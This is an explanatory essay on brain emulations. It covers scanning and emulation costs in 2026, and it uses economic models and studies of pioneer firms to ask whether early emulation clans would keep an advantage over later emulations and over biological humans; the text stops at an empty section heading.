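# Conflict between early and later brain emulations, and between emulations and biological humans

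## What brain emulations are and which groups could come into conflict

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Science fiction writers have used the idea for decades, and in 2008 the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for building emulations. If the work succeeds, biological humans would live alongside emulations. Some emulations would remember growing up before the technology existed, and others would have known little else. Property systems, job markets, governments and laws would have to accommodate all of these groups.

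### From a living brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes brain emulation as recording, mapping and modelling. Researchers record a living brain to learn how its neurons fire. They then map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. They preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and for the synapses (the junctions between them), tune the unknown values until the model's firing matches the recordings, and connect the model to a robotic or simulated body.

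The same paper distinguishes emulation from simulation, a difference that matters for property and law. A simulation matches what a brain does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes inside the brain at some chosen level of detail. The paper gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. It would also have the person's attachments and grudges, and a fair argument that it still owns the person's house and shares.

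Because an emulation is software, a computer can copy it like any other file. Each copy starts with the same memories and skills, and the copies then diverge as they have new experiences. All the copies descended from one scanned person make up a clan. Copying a trained emulation takes only hardware and electricity, whereas raising and training a human professional takes a quarter of a century.

An emulation's speed could also be adjusted. Speed is the number of years an emulation experiences, called subjective years, in one calendar year. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson thinks speeds from a million times slower than human to a million times faster are plausible, with running costs rising in proportion to speed. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation that waited a day for a biological human's reply would experience almost three subjective years.

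An emulation also has no fixed lifespan and can last as long as someone pays for its hardware and the society around it survives. When biological humans die, their wealth and positions eventually pass to younger people. Emulations would have no such automatic turnover, though Hanson expects their minds to become less flexible with long experience, so that old ones retire and run at slow speeds.

### Hanson's baseline scenario

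*The Age of Em* is the most detailed account of a society of emulations. Hanson assumes that the technology exists, then applies standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to work out what the world would be like.

In Hanson's argument, if an emulation earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy and putting it to work. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes the wage down, until it falls to about the cost of the hardware, energy, cooling and space that one emulation needs. Hanson therefore expects most emulations to live near subsistence, working for half or more of their waking hours. Employers can copy the best worker as cheaply as a mediocre one, so most emulations would descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, and a few clans would probably hold much of the wealth.

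An emulation economy could grow quickly because factories can make hardware, and so workers, far faster than families can raise children. Hanson suggests it would double every month or so, and he supports this figure with past growth rates. By his estimate, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years under industry. Doubling monthly would multiply output about four thousand times in a year. But to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, so its economy would seem to grow more slowly than today's economy does to us. The whole era might last a calendar year or two and feel like millennia to those living in it.

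Biological humans in this scenario cannot compete for work at subsistence wages. They live away from the hot, dense cities where the emulations run, and most retire comfortably on their investments in the emulation economy. Their comfort depends on having owned assets beforehand and on the emulations continuing to respect that ownership.

Hanson offers this as a rough forecast that assumes emulations arrive before any other machine able to replace human workers wholesale, and that no strong government controls their numbers. He calls the details "educated and often weak guesses", and he is trying to predict what will happen rather than recommend it. The wage argument deserves more trust than the growth figures because it depends on little more than cheap copying and open competition, and anyone who rejects it has to deny one of those. The growth figures extend a pattern with very few data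 points, and Hanson calls such predictions "clearly fantastic".

### The three groups, and people who belong to two of them

A biological human is a person living in a human body who has not been emulated. Biological humans start with nearly all the land, companies, votes and armies. An early emulation is an emulation of someone who grew up before emulations existed, which could be anyone alive today. A later emulation is one scanned, raised or trained after an emulation economy had become established.

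Whether an emulation counts as early or later depends on both its upbringing and when it arrived. Upbringing shapes its habits, skills and values, while arrival time determines what it or its clan could buy or claim before others arrived. Usually both put an emulation in the same group, but not always.

A woman born in 2010 whose brain is scanned thirty years after the emulation economy began would be early by upbringing but late by arrival. Her habits, formed before emulations existed, would handicap her in competing for jobs, as they would the early emulations. Unless she invested well during her biological life, she would have none of the wealth that the first emulations gathered, so she would side with the later ones in a dispute over property.

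A clan whose founder was among the first people scanned could store a copy of her from soon after the scan and later educate it afresh for the new economy. That copy would have up-to-date skills and the backing of the clan's accumulated wealth, so it would be a later emulation by training but an incumbent by family and property. If many clans did this successfully, the contest between early and later emulations would become one between old and new clans. It might also move inside the clans, where retrained copies could want the positions that older copies hold.

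Whether an emulation counts as early or later depends on the dispute. Ownership disputes turn on when its clan arrived, and competition for jobs on how the individual learned to work. Some biological humans may also become emulations, and anyone who expects to be scanned one day has a reason to care how the law treats emulations. But with present methods, mapping a brain destroys it, so nobody could go on living in a body alongside their own emulation.

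Almost nobody has written directly about conflict between early and later emulations. Most writers on emulation have asked whether it is possible, when it will come, and whether the copy would be conscious or would be the same person. Hanson describes a settled emulation economy at far greater length than any conflict between its generations. Bostrom, Sandberg, Carl Shulman and Peter Eckersley have written on the politics and dangers of emulation, but mainly about other conflicts. An argument that the generations would clash has to combine their work with general theories of first-mover advantage and of war, and it remains an inference.

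### Where the technology stands in 2026

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fly. Most of the figures in the table below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. The figures for the two flies come from FlyWire, the consortium that mapped the female brain, and from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

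| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ | complete, about ten datasets |
| Fruit fly, adult | 139,255 (female brain); 166,700 (male brain and nerve cord) | 0.04 mm³ | complete for both |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | whole brains imaged, proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | about 1 mm³ |
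| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | about 1 mm³ |

The map of the male fly's brain, published in September 2026, is the largest whole-brain map so far. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI did much of the tracing. The mapped human sample is 0.00007% of a brain.

Simulation has gone furthest in the same small animals. Worm models in a simulated body reproduce basic behaviours. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to groom itself and eats, and some people online called it an uploaded fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons wired according to the female map, but each is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold. Of the more than a thousand neurons that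 run from brain to body, only a handful steer the virtual fly, through links that the team set by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The non-profit Carboncopies, in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, objected to the word "upload" and asked the field to agree on definitions and tests of success. The objection is fair, because the model does not yet behave like a fly in general, let alone like one particular fly.

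Engineers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were simplified and the wiring was not copied from a real brain. Cost is one obstacle to mapping that wiring. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, which estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading. A human brain has 2,000 to 4,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that AI tracing has greatly reduced costs, to roughly $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish work. At that price, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

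A map of the brain's wiring would not be enough to emulate it. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but very little of its chemistry, so they miss the receptors and ion channels that help set how strongly it acts. Recordings of neural activity could fill some of the gaps, but no one has yet recorded every neuron of any animal at once. Researchers have come closest with the zebrafish larva, recording about 80% of its brain. They also know too little about how synapses change over hours and days, which may be the most important gap for questions of wealth and power. An emulation with fixed synapses might hold a conversation for a few minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory, learn a job or keep a promise, so it could hardly take part in an economy as either an incumbent or a newcomer.

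Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute where one of the report's co-authors works, thinks a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a newly funded project at Stanford plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though questions remain about its feasibility and use. A model that only learned to reproduce such data would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

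### What the first emulations would cost

The human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and a computer running an emulation has to keep the state of each one in fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes one to three petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A rough calculation from 2026 starts from their data, adds the extra state that learning requires, subtracts what engineers might save by dropping the weakest synapses, and gets one to three and a half petabytes. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 chips of that class.

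In the middle case, an emulation needs 20,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, running it costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Spending more would not make it much faster. The model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish each step before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, each chip would have ten microseconds per step, too little time for its share of the arithmetic. The limit on such hardware seems to be about five times human speed, far below the thousandfold speed of Hanson's typical emulation.

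On these numbers, the first emulations would be few, and each would need a government, a large company or a billionaire to pay for it. The subsistence wages Hanson describes would not be possible, because an hour of an emulation's work would cost at least forty times what a senior professional charges.

The estimate is weak because it is based on today's chip prices, and hardware may be far cheaper by the time emulation arrives if that is decades away. A 200-fold fall in cost, between seven and eight halvings, would bring an emulation running at human speed down to a professional's hourly rate. Scanning would probably still be a huge undertaking, so few people would be scanned at first in either case. But if computing is already cheap when the first good scan succeeds, those few could become millions of copies within months. The size of the first clans' lead therefore depends heavily on whether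 cheap computing arrives before or after the first good scan.

Other kinds of AI are now far ahead of emulation. Language models already do much skilled office work, while no laboratory has faithfully emulated even a worm. Hanson's guess that emulations would be the first machines to replace human workers wholesale looks wrong. The 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could instead run one or two thousand copies of a leading AI model. Better AI may well make emulation arrive sooner, since it can do the tracing and proofreading, but emulations would then enter a labour market that AI had already filled.

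Hanson's scenario therefore depends on emulations still mattering when they arrive. They might, if governments halted the development of other AI, or if employers and voters insisted on human minds in certain posts. People may also want to be emulated so they can go on living after their bodies fail. These emulations would be owners more than workers, so much of the argument about wages would not apply to them. They could still hold property for centuries while newcomers sought a share of it.

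## How arriving first could become a lasting advantage

Emulations that can hold property for centuries have plenty of time both to build on an early start and to lose it. A first-mover advantage is a gain from starting earlier, beyond any gain from being better. In an emulation economy, it could come from capital that compounds, from skill and reputation in an occupation, from customers who prefer clans they know, from owning hardware and scans, or from writing the first rules. The value of each depends on how fast the economy grows.

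### What a head start is worth

Suppose two clans start with the same sum, reinvest everything and grow as fast as the economy, but one starts a time L earlier. If the economy doubles in a time T, the earlier clan is always 2^(L/T) times as rich as the later one. In today's economy, which doubles about every fifteen years, a three-month lead makes the earlier clan 1.01 times as rich. If the economy doubles every month, the same lead makes it 8 times as rich. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 blog post, Hanson puts the next doubling time at between a week and a month. With weekly doubling, the earlier clan would be about 8,000 times as rich.

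The ratio lasts only if both clans keep growing at the same rate. Suppose the leader doubles every month and the follower grows 10% faster, at 1.1 doublings a month. The follower starts three months, or three doublings, behind and makes up a tenth of a doubling each month, so it catches up in 30 months. The wait is the lead time divided by the proportional difference in growth rates (three months divided by 0.1), so it is the same whether the economy doubles in a month or in fifteen years.

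But 30 months is longer than Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last. After a year the leader would still be about three and a half times as rich as the follower. The full 30-month wait would feel like 2,500 years to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed.

A lead gained before fast growth begins is worth much less than one gained during it. Years could pass before emulations became cheap enough to change the economy. If ten years passed at today's growth rate, a clan that had invested from the start would be 1.6 times as rich as one that began at the end. Once the economy was doubling monthly, a clan could gain the same lead by starting three weeks early. The large advantage therefore goes to whoever owns productive assets when fast growth begins, which might be the first emulations or the companies and governments that paid for them.

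### Capital that compounds

Biological humans seldom keep a fortune growing for long. In the 2012 blog post *Future Wealth Inequity*, Hanson points out that they have roughly similar lifespans, spend more as they get richer, and often have heirs with different habits. An emulation could reinvest steadily for as long as it could pay for its hardware. Hanson therefore expects wealth to be more unequal among emulations than among people today.

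Hanson measures wealth inequality with the tail power, which describes how quickly the number of rich people falls as the size of the fortune rises. At a power of 1, half as many people have $2 billion or more as have $1 billion or more. At a power of 1.4, only 38% as many do. A lower power therefore means more inequality. Individual wealth today has a power of about 1.4, while the sizes of firms and cities have powers close to 1. The economist Gabaix gets 1.03 for large American cities. Hanson expects the power for emulations' wealth to fall from 1.4 to about 1.

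When the power a is above 1, the richest fraction p of people hold p^(1−1/a) of all wealth. If a is 1.4, the richest 1% hold 0.01^0.286, or about 27%, of all wealth.

That formula doesn't work at a power of 1, but we can add up the fortunes directly. The second-largest is half the largest, the third is a third of it, and so on. A billion such fortunes add up to 21.3 times the largest one, and the top ten million add up to 16.7 times. The top 1% therefore hold 16.7/21.3, or about 78%. About 24,000 of the billion holders would own half of everything, compared with 88 million at a power of 1.4. These sums apply the power law to everyone, but in real data it fits only the rich, so the comparison between the two powers is more reliable than the individual figures.

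*Old Money Goes Broke*, another post by Hanson, gives a simple model of what sets the power. Fortunes fluctuate at random by an amount s, and a force c pulls them back towards the average. The power is 1 + c/s. Today's 1.4 means that c is 0.4 times s, so large fortunes shrink on average and newly rich people replace the old rich. A power of exactly 1 requires c to be zero.

Hanson's forecast therefore assumes that almost nothing reduces large emulation fortunes towards the average. Taxes, theft or expropriation would do this. Copying could too, because a founder who splits her fortune equally among a thousand copies leaves each with a thousandth of it. Hanson does expect some emulations to spend their wealth this way while others hoard it.

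Even if c were zero, fortunes would still rise and fall by chance. A society could be extremely unequal while the people who are rich keep changing. The tail power describes how large the biggest fortunes are, but it cannot show whether the first arrivals own them.

### Skill, reputation and familiar clans

The other channels resemble those economists have studied in firms. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), trace the advantages of early firms to four sources: technology that rivals cannot copy, scarce resources that the firm takes first, the money and effort customers would need to spend to switch, and network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. They stress that none of these works automatically.

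In an emulation economy, a clan's skill would give it an advantage, much as technology does for a company. The first clan to train an excellent tax lawyer could copy her for every client and spread the cost of her training over all the copies. Clients could also judge new copies by earlier ones, so the clan would build a reputation quickly. According to *The Age of Em*, employers would usually copy whole teams together. A newcomer would then have to outdo a group that had already learned to work together.

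Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, much as a few brands dominate most product categories today. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he estimates that copies of a few hundred people would make up most of the population, fewer than the thousand or so people in his book. He thinks familiarity would help these clans, because emulations may prefer to deal with types of people they have known all their lives. But he doubts any clan would make up more than a third of the population.

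Customers' habits can protect a leader even when rivals offer the same thing. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of money-market funds, which competitors can imitate very easily. On average, the first fund in a category had 29% of the market, the second 19% and the third 6%. Another study found that the first discount grocery chain in Trondheim kept an advantage even though the stores were much alike.

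Copying might make such habits last even longer among emulations. In an ordinary growing market, new customers arrive without loyalties, so a newcomer can compete for them. But a copied emulation would already trust its original's accountant. Newcomers would have a better chance with emulations of people scanned later, who would bring different habits.

Skill is harder to protect because rivals learn. Lieberman and Montgomery report that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and did so within four years in 60% of cases. They also cite a study of 46 major products, in which the average time before a competitor appeared fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

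In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, a lead of 3.4 years makes the leader only 1.17 times as large as the follower. If the economy doubled monthly and imitation sped up as much as growth did, a rival to an emulation clan would appear within about a week, and the ratio would still be 1.17. If imitation still took 3.4 calendar years, the leader would be about two trillion times as large. Nothing could grow that far ahead in practice, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the speed of imitation. One reason to expect imitation to speed up is that a week gives an emulation running at a thousand times human speed 19 subjective years to study a competitor.

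Skills also go out of date. Three calendar months at that speed are 250 subjective years, or several working lives, so no individual could hold a position throughout without retraining. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how established firms delay better products to protect sales of their existing ones. Older members of a clan might resist training their own replacements for a similar reason, which would help later emulations who learned the new work from the start.

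### Hardware and scans

An early clan or company could gain an advantage by acquiring scarce assets. It could buy the sites with the cheapest power and cooling, sign long contracts with chip factories, and buy the rights to scans of exceptionally able people. Because scanning destroys the brain, nobody could scan the same person again, so whoever controlled the file would control the supply of copies of that person.

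Sites keep their value better than machines do. In an economy that doubles monthly, hardware from three months ago makes up at most an eighth of what is in use now. An owner would have to double its hardware every month to keep its share. If it stopped buying, its share would soon be trivial, even if the old machines still worked.

A scan's value depends on whether anyone can find a substitute. Billions of other people could be scanned, some of them perhaps just as able, and later scans would probably be more accurate. A thief who copied the file could also set up a rival group of copies of the same person. A scan is therefore most valuable early on, when few exist, and its owner does best to buy lasting assets during that period.

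Network effects could help or hurt an early owner. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research which found that strong network effects help pioneers survive when a new generation of a product works with the old one but competing brands do not work with each other. The same research found that strong network effects hurt pioneers when competing brands work together but the new generation does not work with the old. If each company's emulations ran only on its own hardware, and each new model could run the old files, clans would find it hard to leave the first company, whereas an open file format would make leaving easy.

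Arriving too early can be a disadvantage. Lieberman and Montgomery describe makers of chip-printing machines who failed because they introduced new models before the necessary masks and chemicals were ready. If the first brain scan were made decades before computing became cheap, its owner might be in the same position, paying heavily to run one mind while others waited for prices to fall.

### The chance to write the first rules

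Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, argue that the first person emulated will "set the tone" for what follows. They would choose a volunteer between 21 and 65 who dislikes conflict and has little interest in power, and they would exclude everyone who worked on the project, along with their families. Their reason is that the first emulation will inevitably become superintelligent, but they offer little support for this beyond its perfect memory and speed. The first emulations would not have such a large lead over everyone else if they ran at no more than about five times human speed.

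The first emulations could still have a more ordinary influence, on the law. Courts and lawmakers would have to decide whether a copy owns part of its original's property, who may delete it, and who owns a scan. People who had already been emulated would be the obvious ones to consult, and they would have strong views. Feygin and colleagues' rule barring insiders, if adopted, would at least keep the technology's owners from also being its first clan.

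Early rules last when people build their lives around them. Once clans have divided their property, signed contracts and made millions of copies under one inheritance law, changing that law would harm many of them. But early emulations would be few, so biological humans would hold nearly all the votes at first and could write the rules without them. If emulations later got votes and their population doubled every month, those alive on a given day would make up an eighth of all emulations three months later. An early clan could keep its majority only if it copied itself as fast as the rest and its copies could vote.

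### How pioneer firms have fared

If the ways firms can benefit from arriving first worked reliably, the first company to sell a new product would usually still lead its market. Older studies suggested something close to this, with pioneers holding about 30% of the market on average. But the databases they used excluded failed firms and relied on firms' descriptions of themselves. In the main database, 52% of firms described themselves as pioneers.

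Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 50 kinds of product using articles and books, many of them written while the markets were forming. The following results cover 36 of the 50. An "early leader" is the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share in 1990 | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the market | 11% | 53% |

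On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years. MITS sold personal computers before Apple or IBM did, but few people now remember it. Pioneers in durable goods such as dishwashers failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for goods such as soft drinks. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technical change in durable goods. Emulation would also involve rapid technical change, so the 67% figure is probably the better guide.

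Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis sometimes define a market too broadly. They would call Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copiers, whereas Golder and Tellis treat it as a latecomer to copying. Under narrower definitions, more pioneers would count as successful. Other studies that Lieberman and Montgomery review find that being first either helps firms survive or makes no difference. In one study of profits, pioneers did better than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and worse after that. Successful pioneers may also have been better firms to begin with, in which case being first did not cause their success.

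The comparison suggests that the lasting incumbents would be clans that arrived with money and useful skills just as computing became cheap, rather than the first people scanned. Any one early clan's position therefore looks fragile. There is less reason to think that early emulations as a group would lose their lead, because the early leaders in these markets also entered before most of their competitors, and more than half were still ahead decades later. Someone scanned late would face established clans regardless of which early clans had won.

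### Why early adopters have gained less over time

Hanson describes a similar weakening over a much longer history in *Outside View of Singularity*. He argues that early adopters gained from each shift to faster growth, such as those brought by farming and then industry, but gained less each time. He suggests three causes, which apply to emulations to different degrees.

One cause is that fewer generations now pass during each doubling of the economy. If a generation lasts 25 years, a doubling took about ten thousand generations among foragers, forty among farmers and less than one under industry. If an early lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling, the leaders' descendants have had fewer and fewer generations in which to displace everyone else. Emulation could reverse this trend. If the economy doubled every month, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would go through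 more than three generations per doubling, even if each new emulation took 25 subjective years to raise. Copying would make the generations far shorter. Hanson accepts that this cause depends on the length of a generation.

The second cause is that people have become better at sharing information. When groups could not learn from each other, a useful discovery spread only as the descendants of those who had it replaced other people. Now other groups can adopt it directly. A reader replied to Hanson's post that farming and factory methods are hard to hide, whereas a company can keep software hidden on its own server. This objection also applies to emulations, because a clan could hide the file of its best-trained member. But that member's copies would have to work with clients and colleagues, who could learn from watching them.

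Hanson's third cause is that groups which depend on each other cannot easily displace each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a much larger advantage over outsiders. Emulation clans might depend on each other in the same way. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes work teams that combine members of several clans. A leading clan that needed other clans' engineers and managers would share much of its gain with those clans. Biological humans, who would no longer be needed for work, would be more like the outsiders.

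Inequality within each era has moved the other way. Hanson notes that family sizes have long had a tail power of about 2, so very large families are rare, while nations, cities and firms now have a tail power of about 1, so very large ones are more common. Farming made large cities and states possible, and industry made large firms possible, because more people could coordinate and succeed or fail together. An emulation clan would be another large group of this kind, whose members share memories and a reputation.

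The two trends are compatible. Being first now matters less for getting ahead, while those who do get ahead can grow larger than before. If both trends continued, the emulation economy would have a few enormous clans, but many of them might not be the earliest. The evidence for the first trend is thin because it comes from only a few transitions, and emulation may reverse one of the trend's causes.

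### When a lead feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) works out when a pioneer's lead would keep growing instead of shrinking as rivals catch up. The report is about two competing economies that use artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the work humans can), but its conditions can be applied to emulations.

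Sytsma models the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. The gaps tend to close as the follower copies the leader and the leader's market fills up. But they can widen, because the leader learns to improve a technology by using it, better technology encourages wider use, and extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage when the forces widening the gaps are stronger than those closing them.

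This can happen when better technology directly speeds up the next improvement, as when AI does AI research. It can also happen without that, if use and quality reinforce each other strongly enough. When hardware is plentiful, the condition is

βρ > λₓλ_z

where β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close by themselves.

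When hardware is scarce, the leader has to buy more of it before it can use the technology more widely. If investment responds quickly to profits, the lead then grows when

βμ > λₓ(λ_h − μ)

where μ is how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware, and λ_h is the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself.

One of Sytsma's examples has β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and all three closing rates at 0.15. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows because the left side of the inequality, 0.08, is greater than the right side, 0.0225. With scarce hardware and μ = 0.05, the lead shrinks because 0.01 is less than 0.015. But if the leader responds twice as strongly, so that μ = 0.1, the lead grows again because 0.02 is greater than 0.0075. Scarce hardware can therefore hold a leader back or protect it from competition, depending on how much the leader reinvests.

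Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of three months to two years. The gap eventually closed in about 20% of them, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the growing gaps larger. Where investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader became a hundred times richer within twenty years rose from 46% to 62% as the head start lengthened. Technology improved itself in 96% of the runs that produced a hundredfold gap. Sytsma chose a range of values in which technology improved itself in about five out of every eight runs, so these percentages are not forecasts.

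A faster emulation economy would not by itself make a lead more likely to grow. Each side of Sytsma's conditions is a product of two rates, so speeding up all the rates equally leaves the comparison unchanged. It matters more whether clans can learn and reinvest faster than their rivals can copy them.

A clan of emulations copied from one person would probably not gain a lasting advantage from arriving first if it lived on wages. Each copy learns only from its own experience, and nobody knows how to merge the memories of two copies. The clan could copy its most experienced member, but the new copies would start with only that member's experience, while a company that runs ordinary AI can train its next model on the work of every copy. If competition also pushed wages down to the cost of running an emulation, as Hanson expects, the clan would have little left to invest in hardware.

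Companies and clans that owned hardware would be in a stronger position, because they would collect rent from the workers and could spend most of it on more machines, which newcomers would need before they could work at all. A clan that designed chips or emulation software could also build a growing lead if it kept its discoveries secret and each one helped it make the next.

Sytsma's model has only two competitors and leaves out political responses, but an emulation economy might have hundreds of clans that trade and invest in each other. A newcomer who could buy shares in the leading hardware companies would grow richer along with them. The existing owners would still have more, but her share of total wealth would no longer shrink. If the owners kept those shares to themselves, she would fall further behind however well she worked.

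## Why later emulations could be better suited to the new world

A later emulation that owns nothing can still displace an earlier one by doing the work better. How much better it has to be depends on how far wages exceed the cost of running an emulation. In his review of *The Age of Em*, the blogger Peter McCluskey asks whether Hanson means 50% above that cost or 1%, and thinks he hints at 50%. At 50%, an early emulation could produce a third less than its rivals and still cover its running cost, but at 1% it could produce only about 1% less. Later emulations might outproduce earlier ones by enough to displace them because employers could choose them from a larger pool, they had grown up with emulation, their scans were better, or their minds were younger.

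### A larger pool to choose from

The first people scanned may be whoever is available. In *Will young ems be created?* (2016), McCluskey names two likely groups: people whose bodies a cryonics company froze after death, and the very rich. Neither group would have been chosen for skill at emulation work, and nobody would yet know what that work demands. Later employers could see which emulations had done well and look for similar people to scan.

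If aptitude for the work follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a billion about 6.1 (on an IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points). But tests are imperfect. If test scores correlated at 0.5 with job performance, searching a billion people instead of a thousand would gain only half of that difference.

The size of the candidate pool matters more when a job needs several rare traits at once. If three unrelated traits each occur in one person in a hundred, only one person in a million has all three. A thousand early volunteers would probably include no such person, while eight billion people would include about 8,000.

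One such trait might be a willingness to make spurs, Hanson's name for copies that do a short task and then end or retire. *The Age of Em* estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. An early emulation who refused to end spurs because they thought it was killing someone would be far too expensive, even if wages were 50% above cost. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Hanson's work points out that employers would not have to change anyone's mind, because they could copy the few who accept the practice and ignore everyone else.

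### Growing up with emulation

McCluskey guesses that people who live as emulations from childhood will adapt better than those who upload as adults, and so be more productive. Migrant families give this some support, since children usually end up speaking the new country's language better than their parents. An emulation would have to get used to stranger things than a new language, such as colleagues who share its memories and friends who run at a different speed.

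Training could widen the gap between early and later emulations. Hanson expects trainers to want varied results from young emulations and consistent results from workers. They could put many copies of one promising student through different experiences and then copy whichever turned out best. Someone educated before emulation grew up only once, and nobody can know which other schooling would have suited her better.

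Some early emulations might be better prepared than others. In his interview with Klein for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson suggests that parents consider teaching their children to be willing to emigrate to the emulation world.

Better scanning probably matters less than upbringing. Early scans will miss details, but only clans whose scans were good enough would have become rich incumbents. Any remaining flaws in their emulations would be subtle, such as a memory that degrades after decades of new learning.

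### Whether minds stiffen with age

Hanson's most contested claim is that an emulation's mind would grow less flexible with experience, even though its hardware never wore out. He estimates that an emulation's useful career would last perhaps a subjective century. At a thousand times human speed, that career would take 37 calendar days. On the first hardware, running at no more than five times human speed, it would take at least twenty years.

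He bases the claim on a pattern he sees in many systems, including brains, software, product designs, species and single cells. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he argues that anything that adapts to one setting becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He explains this by separating a system's architecture from its content, which is whatever people can change without disturbing the rest. The more content a system builds on its architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. An experienced lawyer can easily learn a new statute but may struggle if the whole idea of a client changes.

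The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, answers that software often becomes more flexible as it is revised. The core of the Linux operating system has more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and it now runs on far more kinds of machine than the PCs Linus Torvalds wrote it for. In his view, old people instead learn less because their brains lose neurons and become inflamed, and because they have less to gain from a new skill when they already make a living from an old one. Software would not suffer the physical damage.

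Hanson replies that systems like Linux lasted because their architecture suited a stable problem, and that programmers start again when the problem changes enough. This is a reasonable account of Linux, but it makes his claim that software rots hard to test, because he can explain any old system that still adapts by saying its architecture happened to fit. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, he was still arguing that large codebases inevitably rot.

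Some human mental abilities decline with age, but research has not settled why. Psychologists distinguish fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, from accumulated (or crystallised) ability, such as vocabulary and professional knowledge. A December 2025 paper quoted in the Pagosa Daily Post's *READY, FIRE, AIM* column puts the peak of fluid intelligence near age 20. According to a medical review quoted by a forum commenter, ryathal, many fluid abilities peak in the twenties and then fall by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that rate, an average 25-year-old would drop one standard deviation by age 75, to below about 84% of 25-year-olds. Accumulated knowledge lasts much longer and often grows into a person's sixties.

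Performance in work that draws on both kinds of ability peaks at an age between the peaks of the two. Hanson puts peak productivity today at 40 to 50. A passage from his book, reproduced in *Book Review*, cites research finding that painters who work by trial and error do their best work at 46 to 52, while those who start from a new concept do theirs at 24 to 34. If emulations follow the same pattern, older ones would keep the jobs that reward long practice, and younger ones would take the jobs created by the new economy.

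But all of this evidence comes from brains that were deteriorating physically while they gained experience. If most of the decline comes from physical damage, an emulation scanned at 25 could keep a young person's quickness while its knowledge grew for centuries, and early emulations would have the better minds. If most of it comes from experience, Hanson is right and the early emulations would need replacing. Nobody can tell which cause matters more until an emulation has lived long enough to show it.

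Third, engineers might learn to rejuvenate an old mind. On a mailing list in 2016, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that brains are modular, so an emulation could keep its important memories and clear out the rest. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared this to cleaning up decades-old financial software without the source code. An early emulation can more easily become young again by going back to an earlier copy.

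### Old clans with young minds

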